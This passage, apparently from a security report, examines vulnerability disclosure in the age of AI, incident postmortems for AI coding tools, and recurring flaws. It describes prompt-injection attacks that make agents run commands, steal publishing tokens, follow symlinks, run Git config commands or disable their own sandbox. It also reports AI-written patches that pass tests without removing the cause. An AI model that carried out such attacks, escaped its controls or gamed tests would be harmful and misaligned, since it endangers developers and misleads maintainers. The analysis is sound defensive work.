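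He also reports that the average time between a patch and the first attack has fallen from about 63 days in 2018–19 to minus seven days, which means attacks now begin a week before the patch on average. An attacker who strikes before a patch exists cannot have learned of the flaw from that patch. The figure is therefore evidence that attackers find or obtain flaws early, but it shows little about how fast they can develop an attack from a patch.

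### Should embargoes become shorter, or end?

Keeping a flaw secret for months does less good if others can find it quickly. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on the oss-security mailing list, Tim Shephard of ROI AI (2026) argued for shorter periods of exposure and more work on removing weak patterns from old code. But overloaded maintainers may miss a deadline that is too short, leaving a public flaw without a fix.

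Others in the discussion questioned whether AI-found flaws should have an embargo at all. Jeremy Stanley, a maintainer, was "sorely tempted" to treat any such flaw as easy for others to find. Jacob Bachmeyer added that embargoes can delay the patch because maintainers have to work in secret. Someone else who runs the same tool may find the flaw and either report it again or exploit it.

ROI AI opposed publishing the reports because it said this would put maintainers under more time pressure and help attackers. It preferred to work on the fix in public while leaving out sensitive details. Madhavapeddy's experience is a problem for this compromise, since an agent may need only the fix, or a rough idea of what it concerns, to find the vulnerability.

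curl chose to separate flaws by severity. Since 26 October 2026, it has handled those of low or medium severity in public from the start, and kept only high and critical ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says that more than 90% of recent submissions were clearly below high severity. He hopes outsiders will help to assess reports and check fixes. Researchers with AI tools already search each new curl fix for mistakes and similar flaws nearby, and he would rather they did so before the release.

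Stenberg accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to use minor flaws. He considers it unlikely that someone will post a serious flaw publicly by mistake, because finders almost never understate a problem. A better objection is that rating each flaw separately could miss how an attacker might combine several modest flaws into a serious one, a risk Shephard raised about AI-assisted attacks in general.

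Stenberg (2026) explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* that, under the new process, curl sends the full details to the CVE database only when it releases the fixed version, perhaps several weeks after the discussion becomes public. Until then, an attacker can read about the flaw on GitHub, but a company that relies on a scanner won't get an alert.

curl still keeps its worst flaws secret. In October it received a report of a high-severity flaw, moved its next release forward by a few weeks and withheld the details until release day, as Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, describes. That release fixed 21 less serious flaws as well, all of which curl would now handle in public.

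For most projects, curl's division is sensible. Keeping flaws secret takes maintainers a lot of work, so they should do it only for the flaws that could do the most damage. But the division suits a project with experienced people who can judge severity quickly, and many small projects have nobody who can.

### Can faster releases keep up?

Madhavapeddy describes a different approach at Google, which sends small, frequent updates directly to Chrome users. If a fix reaches users about as soon as it appears in the public code, attackers have little time to study it. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises his article as a call for faster patching and releases.

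He recognises that most open-source projects cannot copy Google, because they do not control the computers that run their software. A new version of a library such as cohttp reaches users only after other developers include it in their own products. A coding agent that updates itself is much more like Chrome, so its maker could reasonably release each security fix on the day it becomes public.

Katie Moussouris of Luta Security doubts that speed alone will be enough. She identifies bottlenecks in both writing and installing patches. Faster releases relieve neither if a company already has more updates than it can test. She recommends exposing less software to attack and getting better at detecting intrusions that occur before a patch is installed. Both measures would also help against unreported flaws.

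### Would it help if reports came with a fix?

If AI can find thousands of flaws, it might also be able to fix them. Anthropic included proposed patches with many of its reports to curl, along with programs that reproduce the problems. Stenberg says a few patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work through the long report and write the fix.

A test by the password-manager company 1Password found more serious problems. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six vulnerabilities that had become public between March and May 2026. Two were in AI developer tools, Spring AI (a framework for adding AI to applications) and Gemini CLI. The others were in Chrome, the Linux kernel, the messaging software ActiveMQ and the mail server Exim.

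The researchers varied the instructions and the working method. Depending on the run, a model had one attempt, could check its work and try again, or could explore freely. They withheld the official fixes from the models and excluded from the scores any attempt in which a model tried to look one up. A patch succeeded only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change how the software behaved.

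Both models had a low success rate. They often repaired only some of the vulnerable code, or added a fragile check that passed the tests without removing the cause. They sometimes changed the application's behaviour in ways that were easy to miss. The researchers concluded that highly automated repair was, for now, more likely to cause or hide problems than to fix known flaws.

The researchers deliberately chose difficult flaws whose official fixes affected several parts of the code, so the results probably understate how well the models handle simple bugs, and newer models may do better. The same two models graded the patches, including their own, and people reviewed the cases where the models disagreed.

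The study is still a good reason not to accept a patch merely because it comes with a passing test. A finder's test usually shows that one attack no longer works. The maintainer also needs to know whether a slightly different attack would succeed and whether the change breaks anything for existing users. A finder could save maintainers more time by sending a brief explanation of the cause, a short program that reproduces the flaw, and tests for normal behaviour. Markus Klyver wrote on the mailing list that whoever submits a report should first make sure the bug is real.

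### What can small AI tools do?

Small open-source AI tools get the least help with vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) explains that its scanning service favours established projects that are critical to security, and that brand-new ones do not usually qualify. A recent MCP server with one maintainer would probably be turned away, but anyone with a capable model can still search its code for flaws. Even if the server qualified, joining could make matters worse, because Anthropic designed the service for projects that already keep up with serious reports.

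Such a project can at least limit the work it accepts, and a maintainer working alone could adopt curl's three rules for this in an afternoon. curl asks reporters to write briefly and in their own words, refuses reports by email because it loses track of them, and allows each contributor only two open pull requests at a time.

The maintainer should prepare a release before making the fix for a serious vulnerability public, then publish the fix, the new version and an advisory together. If the CVE identifier is late, as is now happening with rclone, the maintainer can publish the advisory without it.

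How urgent this is depends on how attackers can reach the tool. The rapid attacks on marimo and Langflow, and the suspected one on cohttp, all involved software that can run as a server on the internet, where an attacker can try thousands of addresses without needing a user to do anything. To exploit a flaw like GhostApproval, an attacker must get a developer to open a hostile repository. AI can speed up preparation for that attack, but the attacker still has to wait for a victim. A small project can therefore gain a lot by making its tool accept connections only from the user's own computer and require a password, which OpenCode's web server did not do in 2025.

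## What do postmortems of AI tool incidents explain, and what do they omit?

The organisations behind AI developer tools usually explain what broke and what they fixed. They say less about why nobody noticed sooner, and they rarely confirm later that they made the changes they promised. Six public accounts from 2025 and 2026 fit this pattern. Four followed attacks on Amazon Q Developer, Cline, LiteLLM and OpenCode's hosted Console. In the other two, Anthropic explained why Claude had been giving worse answers, which was not the result of an attack.

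### What should a postmortem contain?

An outsider can learn most from a postmortem that answers six questions:

- When did each event happen? With a dated timeline, users can work out whether the incident exposed them.
- What caused it? The account should trace the whole chain, because an incident often needs several mistakes.
- Why did the safeguards miss it? Most organisations have reviews, tests and alarms, and other developers may rely on the same ones.
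- Whom did it affect, and how many?
- What did the organisation change?
- Did anyone check later that it had made those changes? Promises are easy to make in the week after an incident.

A postmortem can be complete and still be wrong, so it is more trustworthy if outsiders can compare it with records that the organisation does not control.

### Amazon Q Developer, July 2025

In July 2025 a hacker added instructions for wiping users' computers to the Amazon Q Developer extension for VS Code, and Amazon released the altered extension to the public. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* first reported the incident on 23 July. The hacker claimed to be exposing the company's AI "security theater".

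AWS, Amazon's cloud division, published a bulletin that evening. The press report had already been online for about six hours, according to the timestamp on Muffett's (2025) post, *Hacker Plants Computer ‘Wiping’ Commands in Amazon’s AI Coding Agent*.

The first version of AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) credited security researchers with reporting the problem. It said that a change to the code "was attempted" and that the issue had not affected end-users. Customers could reasonably conclude that the malicious code had never left Amazon.

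AWS revised the bulletin 48 hours later to acknowledge that version 1.84.0 had carried the code to users, though a syntax error had stopped it from working. AWS told customers to stop using that version and install 1.85.0. The revised text no longer mentions the researchers.

The revision also attributed the incident to an overly permissive GitHub token in Amazon's automated build system. The hacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and the next release automatically included the code.

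Press accounts of the cause differ. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Amazon’s AI Coding Revealed a Dirty Little Secret* (2025), the hacker proposed an ordinary-looking change in late June, and Amazon approved it without spotting the malicious commands. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) dates the proposal to 13 July and quotes the hacker as saying Amazon then handed over "admin credentials on a silver platter".

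The difference matters for preventing a repeat. If Amazon's staff approved the code, they needed to review proposals more carefully, but if the hacker added it directly with a powerful token, reviewers may have had nothing to approve. SC Media's version fits the bulletin better, because the hacker's proposal could have been a way to obtain the token. AWS does not explain how the hacker got the token.

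SC Media reports that Amazon released version 1.84.0 on 17 July, a date missing from the bulletin. The malicious version was therefore available for up to six days before AWS announced its replacement. The often-repeated figure of 964,000 installs is the extension's total since launch. AWS did not say how many people had installed 1.84.0.

*Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (mbgsec, 2025) reproduces a press statement in which AWS described the incident as "an attempt to exploit a known issue in two open source repositories". The bulletin mentions only the extension's repository and omits how long AWS had known about the issue. If AWS knew before the attack, it would have been most useful to explain why the token still had those permissions.

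Users avoided harm because of a mistake in the code rather than a safeguard. The CVE record is more exact about this than the bulletin. According to the record, as reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), the code ran when a user opened the extension, and only its call to Amazon Q's command-line tool failed. A news report quoted by mbgsec suggests that the hacker made the code harmless on purpose. Even if that is true, Amazon's release process would apparently have let a working version through. The record's severity score of 5.1 (medium) reflects the broken code that Amazon shipped rather than the access the hacker had.

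The hacker reportedly wanted to see whether Amazon would admit the problem. McLaughlin, writing for The Information, concluded that AWS had not done so. That is a fair judgment of the first bulletin but a little harsh on the revised one, in which AWS admitted the central fact and named a cause.

### Cline, February 2026

Cline is an open-source coding agent. On 17 February 2026, somebody used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised version of its command-line tool on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Anyone who installed that version also got OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent they had not asked for.

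Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) fully explains the technical causes. In December 2025 Cline set up an automated process in which Claude read each new issue, or public bug report, on its GitHub page. Claude could run commands, and anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, so a stranger could use prompt injection to make Claude run commands for them. The process also shared stored files with the system that built Cline's nightly releases. An attacker could tamper with those files to get the tokens Cline used to publish its software.

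Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw privately on 1 January and later published his own timeline in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026). The table compares Cline's postmortem with Khan's timeline and a reconstruction by another researcher, Michael Bargury.

| Date | Event | In Cline's postmortem? |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the automated process | Yes |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub | Yes |
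| 8 January to 7 February | Khan tries three more times to reach Cline | No |
| 28 January | An unknown person attacks the process | No |
| 9 February | Khan publishes; Cline removes the process within 30 minutes but deletes the wrong npm token | Yes |
| 10 February | Khan passes on a warning that stolen tokens still work | No |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked every token | No |
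| 17 February | The unauthorised release appears | Yes |

Cline admits that it did not act on Khan's report for 39 days, until he made it public, but it doesn't explain why. Its promise to start monitoring its security address and its GitHub reports implies that nobody had been doing so reliably. In its statement on the git.exe flaw, Cursor also conceded that it had replied slowly but gave no reason.

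The events of 10 and 11 February are a more serious omission. An anonymous person had emailed Khan claiming to hold working tokens for Cline, and he forwarded the message to Cline. Cline replied that it had replaced every token and that users did not need to do anything. Six days later the attacker used a token that Cline had missed. Cline then wrote to Khan, "You were right, and we should have investigated that more carefully".

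The postmortem does explain why a check missed the mistake. Staff looked at an npm page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed one. Other teams can learn from this, but they would learn even more if Cline had disclosed in the postmortem that it trusted the page despite having received a specific warning.

Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted GitHub issue from a public archive and dated the attack to 28 January, 12 days before Khan published. Someone who read only the postmortem might also suspect that Khan's publication gave the attacker the idea, but the attacker appears to have copied tests that Khan had run in a public copy of Cline's repository. Khan bears some of the responsibility, because a private report gives little protection if anyone can see the finder's experiments.

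Bargury thinks the January attacker also published the February release, and Khan presumes the same, but the attacker deleted some of the files that might have settled the question. Bargury believes the person was a bug hunter making a point, which would explain why the release did so little.

Cline maintains that "no malicious code was delivered" in the release and that OpenClaw poses no security risk, but two sources collected in OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), from Amazon and GitHub, list the release as malicious. Cline is right that OpenClaw is a legitimate program. But a scanner ought to flag a program that installs a second AI agent without the user's consent, and the attacker could have chosen a worse program to install just as easily.

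The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours. Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* reports roughly 4,000 downloads, a figure missing from the postmortem. Cline also does not say how it learned of the release. HackerNoobTips, a minor blog, credits the security company StepSecurity with detecting it within 14 minutes. If so, the release stayed available for most of the eight hours after StepSecurity detected it, and Cline should have explained the delay in its postmortem.

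Cline listed specific changes. It removed the automated process, stopped using shared files in the systems that publish releases, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with credentials created for each release. Staff must now test that an old token no longer works instead of relying on a management page. Each new version also carries a signed record of the source code it came from. Users can check that change themselves, but the others are harder to check, including the disclosure process and outside audit that Cline described as still in progress.

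### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program use many companies' models through one interface. Its developers scanned their code with a security tool called Trivy, and the attack reached them through that scanner.

In early March, a group called TeamPCP took control of part of Trivy, a scanner made by Aqua Security. According to *LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026), Aqua Security had earlier discovered leaked credentials and tried to replace them, but had left the attackers a way in. LiteLLM's build system then ran the compromised scanner, which stole the credentials LiteLLM used to publish its releases. On 24 March the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. These versions collected passwords and keys from the computers that installed them.

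LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer published *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) within days of the attack. It identifies three weaknesses on LiteLLM's side. Every step of the build ran in one shared environment, that environment held long-lived publishing credentials, and LiteLLM had not pinned its version of Trivy, so it could receive a compromised one. The account is more useful to other projects that run third-party tools near their credentials because it does not blame Trivy alone.

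The postmortems do not discuss whether LiteLLM could have acted sooner. On 23 March, a day before the malicious release, a message on the oss-security mailing list warned that the attack on the Trivy scanner was continuing and that its known extent was growing. Coopersmith (2026) quotes that message in his notice, *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*. If LiteLLM's staff had seen such warnings, they could have stopped running the scanner and replaced their credentials, although the attackers may already have had what they needed.

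Dholakia and Jaff also don't say how anyone detected the malware. Trend Micro (2026) reports that a bug in the malware made it keep starting copies of itself until the computer crashed. More careful attackers might have gone unnoticed for longer.

The largest discrepancy concerns how long the packages were available. Dholakia and Jaff put it at about 40 minutes. PyPI, which removed the packages from circulation, measured it in PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026):

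| Measure | PyPI's figure |
|---|---|
| Upload to first report | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| First report to quarantine | 1 hour 12 minutes |
| Total exposure | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Downloads of the malicious versions | More than 119,000 |
| Reports from users | 13 |

LiteLLM says the first malicious upload was at 10:39 UTC and estimates that the danger ended at about 11:20, but by PyPI's figures it lasted until after 13:00. PyPI's figures are better evidence because its own systems recorded the uploads and the quarantine. Someone who installed the package at noon UTC and relied on LiteLLM's estimate could have wrongly concluded that they were unaffected. Checking the version number is safer, and LiteLLM named both malicious versions.

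Like OX's totals for MCP, the download count overstates the number of victims, but it shows how exposed LiteLLM's users were. The malicious versions were downloaded about 780 times a minute, compared with a normal rate of around 1,700 for all versions. PyPI inferred that 40% to 50% of installations took the newest version available.

LiteLLM was clearer about who was unaffected. In its first notice, copied in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* (2026), LiteLLM said that customers running the official Docker image were safe because that image used pinned packages. LiteLLM's staff and an outside firm, Veria Labs, independently checked the last 20 releases, and Dholakia and Jaff report no signs of tampering in them. When they wrote, Mandiant, a Google security team brought in by LiteLLM, was still investigating the source of the attack.

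The company replaced its credentials, paused new releases and deleted about 6,000 old branches (separate lines of development) from its repository. It also planned to separate the stages of its build and adopt PyPI's Trusted Publishers, a system that replaces permanent tokens with short-lived ones. By 2 April, PyPI had confirmed that LiteLLM had adopted it. That confirmation is the closest any of these incidents came to an independent check on a promised change, but it covered only one of the changes.

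### OpenCode Console, October 2026

OpenCode's Console is a hosted service that lets a team share access to AI models. A customer saves a key from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and colleagues can use the models without seeing the key. On the night of 16 October 2026, an intruder got into an old system and may have obtained some of these keys.

Anomaly, the company behind OpenCode, emailed affected customers the next morning, less than three weeks after it silently patched the sign-in flaw. It told them to revoke their keys with each provider and create new ones. This was good advice, because deleting a key from Console does not stop a thief from using it. The Hacker News reports that the breach affected 1.4% of Console users, and that Anomaly told everyone who did not get an email that they were safe. Co-founder Dax Raad said that keys stored on a user's own computer never reach the company.

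Anomaly explained little else. It described the breach as "related to a large-scale distillation attack", in which someone collects huge numbers of a model's answers to train a rival model. It did not explain how that led to the theft of customers' keys, though thieves could use the keys to send requests at the customers' expense. It also did not say what the old system was, how the intruder got in or how many people made up the 1.4%. *OpenCode 遭攻击* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports that Anomaly was already retiring the system, according to an email that users shared online.

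Customers supplied some of the missing information. Several reported charges they did not recognise, from about €200 to $1,700, and some said OpenAI or Anthropic had alerted them to unusual use before Anomaly did. These are individual claims, and Anomaly has said only that the keys "may have been exposed". But if the alerts concerned stolen keys, the model providers noticed the theft before Anomaly told its customers.

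Anomaly has not said when the access began, so nobody outside the company can tell how long the exposure lasted, and customers don't know how far back to check their bills. The Hacker News advised them to go back at least to 16 October.

A full postmortem on the first day would have been too much to expect. Anomaly told customers that it could not share more while the incident was continuing, and Raad said on 18 October that attackers were still trying to get in. In its first notice, Anomaly told people to revoke their keys, which was the most important advice to give. But there is no sign that it published a fuller account in the next seven weeks.

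### Anthropic's accounts of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has published two long explanations of periods when Claude performed badly. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) covers the systems that run Anthropic's models, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) covers the coding agent.

| Problem | Introduced | Fixed or reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong type of server | 5 August 2025 | From 4 September |
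| A faulty setting put odd characters and errors into answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September |
| A compiler bug disrupted the choice of words | 25 August 2025 | 4 and 12 September, depending on the model |
| Claude Code reasoned less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April |
| Claude Code kept discarding its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April |
| An instruction to write less made its code worse | 16 April 2026 | 20 April |

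The 2025 account gives unusually precise figures for the harm. The server problem at first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed its traffic made the problem worse, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of those requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server. Some users were affected much more than others, because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first.

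Anthropic also explained why it took weeks to find the causes. Its tests did not detect the drop in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The three faults produced different symptoms for different people, so complaints seemed to contradict each other. A workaround had hidden one fault since December 2024. Engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had solved the underlying problem.

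The 2026 account is almost as detailed. Anthropic chose the lower reasoning setting to make Claude Code respond faster, and now calls that choice "the wrong tradeoff". The loss of earlier reasoning was a bug. Claude Code should have cleared old reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity, but kept clearing it for the rest of the session. Human reviewers, automated reviews and several kinds of test all missed the bug. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, one by hiding it in most command-line sessions.

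Anthropic then checked whether one of its proposed remedies would have helped by giving the faulty code to its automated reviewer again, with more of the surrounding code for context. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. Such a test is more convincing than a promise to review code more carefully, and none of the four security accounts describes anything similar.

Unlike its predecessor, the 2026 account does not give the share of users affected. It also does not mention that in 2025 Anthropic said it had developed more sensitive quality tests and would run tests continuously on its live systems. In 2026, Anthropic's tests again failed at first to reproduce the problems users were reporting.

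This does not prove that Anthropic broke its promises, because the promised tests could have worked as intended and still missed the later problems. The tests were meant to catch faults in the systems that run the models, and the later problems came from Claude Code. But a reader cannot tell whether Anthropic never finished the tests, aimed them at the wrong place or found them too weak. Two or three sentences about the earlier commitments would have made this clear.

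InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) repeats Anthropic's explanation without testing it independently. Outsiders had contributed earlier through their complaints. Anthropic thanked users who had sent specific, reproducible examples and said these were the reason it could find the faults. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, observed that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems".

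### Do vendors explain quality failures more fully than attacks?

Anthropic's two accounts of quality problems are fuller than the four accounts of security incidents, though Cline's comes close. Anthropic wrote none of the security accounts, so the difference may be due to its engineers writing better postmortems rather than to the type of incident.

A vendor has more reason to explain a quality failure than a security failure. Users notice when a coding agent becomes forgetful, and many of them pay for it monthly. In 2025 some accused Anthropic of making Claude worse on purpose to save money. Anthropic directly denied this in an earlier notice, as Willison (2025) noted, and again near the top of its postmortem. A vague explanation would have seemed evasive. Most people who installed the tampered Amazon extension would have seen nothing wrong, so AWS faced less pressure from its users.

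The risk of helping attackers justifies withholding details only until the weakness is fixed. Cline and LiteLLM both explained the causes of their incidents without waiting months.

Legal risk may also affect how much vendors disclose. A customer with a $1,700 bill could use a vendor's admission of carelessness to demand compensation, whereas few people could calculate what a month of slightly worse answers cost them. None of the vendors gives this as a reason for saying little, but their lawyers very likely consider it.

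A vendor may also have less evidence about an intrusion than about a failure it caused itself. It can search its records for every change it made, but an intruder may delete files or use a system that keeps poor logs. The vendor may then be unable to answer some questions, but it can still say which ones.

Companies can write detailed accounts of security incidents when they choose to. Developments Today's *OpenAI says TanStack attack reached two employee devices* describes an account that OpenAI published after an attack through a popular set of open-source libraries. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reports that another OpenAI postmortem described missed warnings in detail but left wider questions about industry controls unanswered.

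This much openness was unusual even for Anthropic, which wrote in 2025 that it did not typically share so much technical detail about its infrastructure. Willison's response gave the company some reason to do so again, since he was "really glad" to see the detail after a bad month for Claude's reliability.

### How do the accounts compare?

Outsiders corrected the accounts of security incidents most effectively where the evidence was public. Bargury could recover a deleted issue because an independent archive had copied it, and PyPI could time the LiteLLM attack from its own records. Customers of OpenCode's Console had only their bills and a few alerts. Anthropic's accounts are the hardest to verify because nobody else can inspect its servers. They score high in the table below because Anthropic explained a lot, but readers have to take most of it on trust.

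The scores in the table reflect only what each organisation published itself. "Partly" means the account leaves out something an affected user or another developer would need. For example, Cline named the bad version but did not say how many times it was downloaded, and LiteLLM gave a timeline that conflicts with PyPI's records.

The last column would take the least work to improve. Three or six months after an incident, an organisation could add a dated note to its postmortem, listing which changes it has finished and which it has dropped.

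| Account | Dated timeline | Cause | Why safeguards missed it | Who and how many | What changed | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, revised bulletin | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Cline | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| LiteLLM | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| OpenCode Console, first notices | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
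| Anthropic, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |

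## Which flaws keep returning, and what do they teach developers?

Four kinds of mistake have recurred across AI developer tools since late 2025. Tools accept a link's name without checking where it leads, run Git inside folders that strangers prepared, let the agent rewrite files that control it, and give secrets to agents that read public text. Developers could have avoided most of these mistakes by following known rules, one of which two major code editor makers adopted in 2021.

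Several vendors received private reports of a problem before anyone published it, so the recurring flaws don't necessarily show that developers ignore each other's failures.

### Links that lead outside the project

Anthropic published an advisory about symbolic links in Claude Code in February 2026. On 26 May, Adversa AI's *SymJack* (2026) showed that the problem extended well beyond Claude Code. In this attack, a hostile repository contains instructions for the agent to copy what looks like a video file. The developer approves only a file copy, but the destination is a link to the agent's own configuration. The copy replaces that configuration, and the agent runs the attacker's program the next time it starts.

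The attack worked on Claude Code, Codex, Grok Build, and the command-line agents from Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Google. Adversa AI says these products have checks on sensitive files that apply when the agent uses its own editing tool but not when it runs an ordinary copy command. GhostApproval, which Wiz published in July, used the editing tool.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rejected Adversa AI's report, largely because the user had trusted the folder or approved the copy. GitHub and xAI had not replied by publication. Cursor closed the report as a duplicate of an earlier one about links, though it agreed that Adversa AI had found a different way to exploit the flaw. The earlier report may have been Wiz's, which Cursor received on 27 February. Cursor fixed its editor on 2 April, but SymJack still worked on the command-line version from 20 May, so the fix evidently did not cover every Cursor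 product or every way of writing a file.

Google's decisions on SymJack and GhostApproval are hard to reconcile. Both attacks require the user to approve a misleading prompt, but Google treated SymJack as users attacking themselves, while it fixed GhostApproval in its Antigravity editor.

Anthropic's reviewers cited a bounty rule that excludes links and aliased commands that bypass permission prompts. Adversa AI thought the rule was meant for shortcuts that developers set up themselves. In November another researcher said the rules did not exclude links, so either the rules had changed or their wording was unclear.

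Claude Code changed anyway, and Adversa AI says the hardened version shows where a link really leads. But in its own comparison of versions 2.1.128 and 2.1.129, the new warning still named only the link for the project's MCP configuration, and the main prompt gave no warning for a private key outside the project.

A tool should follow any links to find a file's real path before deciding whether to ask for approval. It should show that path in the prompt and write nothing until the user agrees. The same check has to cover shell commands that copy or move files. The tool should then write only to the path it showed, in case someone changes a link while the prompt is open.

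Copilot's protection was only partial. It warned about links leading out of the project but displayed the wrong path, and it gave no warning about links to sensitive files inside the project.

### Git settings and programs inside a repository

The planted git.exe flaw that Mindgard reported in Cursor was a repeat of a mistake from five years earlier. After Blaze Information Security reported the problem in GitHub's software in November 2020, GitHub wrote a library that looks for programs safely. Blaze's *Attack of the clones 2* explains that Git Credential Manager Core, a component that handles sign-ins, still made one call without that protection. NVD's *CVE-2020-26233 Detail* lists every version of the component before 2.0.289 as vulnerable.

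Git's settings can cause similar trouble without a planted program file. Git reads some settings from the repository, and several of them name a command for Git to run. One of these settings is meant to speed up Git on large projects by finding changed files, so an editor that checks a project's status when the user opens it can run the attacker's command immediately.

The researcher justinsteven described this publicly in March 2022, in *Git honours embedded bare repos, and exploitation via core.fsmonitor*. VS Code and JetBrains editors had fixed it in December 2021 by not running Git until the user trusted the folder. Git's security team regarded such settings as features and planned no change. Some editor vendors thought Git should fix the problem for everyone, much as OX Security later argued about MCP.

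Coding agents then repeated the mistake. *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, by Nizry, a researcher at the code-security company Sonar, describes how Claude Code checked a project's Git status before asking whether the user trusted the project. Anthropic removed that check from the start-up sequence in November 2025. Nizry found five other Git commands that still ran too early, one of which could start a program chosen by the repository. Anthropic fixed this by 16 December.

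Cursor had a related flaw in February 2026. MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) says a prompt injection could make the agent change a project's Git settings so that Git later ran code outside the sandbox. Cursor fixed it in version 2.5. Hackread's *Cursor AI IDE Vulnerability Allows Code Execution Via Hidden Git Hooks* gives a severity score of 8.1. Its claim that cloning a repository was enough for an attack is too strong, because a Git operation also had to trigger the planted code after the clone.

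On 1 September 2026, Manifold Security, a company that researches AI agents, published eight flaws in seven coding agents under the name GitSpawn. Most of them used the same file-checking setting that justinsteven had described. An ordinary clone does not copy the dangerous settings, so the victim has to receive the project as a complete folder, such as in a zip file or on a shared drive. That makes the attack less likely, but developers do exchange projects this way.

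The table combines details from The Hacker News, *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* by the blogger paddo (2026), and *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents* by grith, a company that sells protection for agents.

| Agent | Reported in 2026 | Vendor's response | Status on 1 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, at start-up | 26 June | Duplicate of a report from the same day | Fixed in 2.1.196 |
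| Claude Code, cloud review | 15 July | Duplicate of an internal ticket | Unpatched in 2.1.252 |
| Codex | By 20 July | Three CVE identifiers | Fixed in 0.131.0 |
| Cursor | By 20 July | Duplicate | Fixed |
| Goose | 13 July | Acknowledged, with a CVE identifier | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
| Qwen Code | 7 July | Accepted | Unpatched in 0.22.3 |
| Grok Build | 14 July | Duplicate | Unpatched in 1.0.13 |
| Hermes Agent | 20 July | No assessment after six contacts | Unpatched in 0.21.0 |

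Claude Code is the most instructive case because the flaw came back after Anthropic had fixed it. Manifold found the old start-up behaviour in version 2.1.193, released on 25 June. Anthropic patched it within days of the report, but a separate command for reviewing code in the cloud still had a similar flaw.

paddo attributes this to the way Anthropic made its repairs. VS Code holds Git back until the user trusts the folder. Anthropic instead turned off dangerous settings in each place where Claude Code called Git, so whoever added a new feature had to remember to do it again. GitHub's 2020 repair failed for much the same reason. A message on Git's mailing list had also warned in 2017 that anyone marking individual settings as unsafe would probably miss some.

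Newer versions of Claude Code appear more secure. In version 2.1.259, paddo could not trigger the start-up flaw in the one mode tested. grith found text in version 2.1.263 for disabling the file-checking setting and inferred that Anthropic had also fixed the cloud-review flaw. That inference is doubtful because the cloud-review flaw used a different setting, which Manifold has not named.

The GitSpawn attack still worked when grith turned on a protection that Git added in October 2022. Many people recommend this protection, but it covers a different version of the attack, in which one repository hides inside another. Turning off the file-checking setting for that Git call stopped the attack.

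Agents should not run Git in an unfamiliar folder until the user trusts it. After that, developers should send every Git call through one shared function that uses the full path to the real Git program and disables any setting that could start another program. If this function is the only way to call Git, every new feature gets the same protection.

Asking users whether they trust a project is not enough on its own. Datadog Security Labs warns that a project may run code as soon as the user trusts it, before they have typed a request. Checking the project first is difficult because an attacker needs only one place to hide code, so the user has to find every possible hiding place.

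Mistakes with links and with Git can also combine. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-55607* explains that the sandbox escape Anthropic fixed in Claude Code 2.1.163 used both to let an attacker overwrite files in the user's home folder.

### Agents that can change their own controls

In December 2025 the security researcher Ari Marzouk published IDEsaster, a collection of more than 30 flaws in AI code editors and coding agents. The flaws received 24 CVE identifiers, and Marzouk found problems in every product tested. Many of the attacks began with prompt injection and then used ordinary editor features, such as settings files, to leak data or run programs. Those features were less risky when only a person could change the settings.

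The success of every attack suggests a common design mistake, although it does not mean that all the products were equally easy to attack. The same mistake appeared in several flaws during 2026. Cursor's agent could change Git's settings, and in the DuneSlide attack it could disable its own sandbox. The flaw that Compass Security demonstrated at Pwn2Own let Codex change its own configuration, and SymJack let agents in six products do the same.

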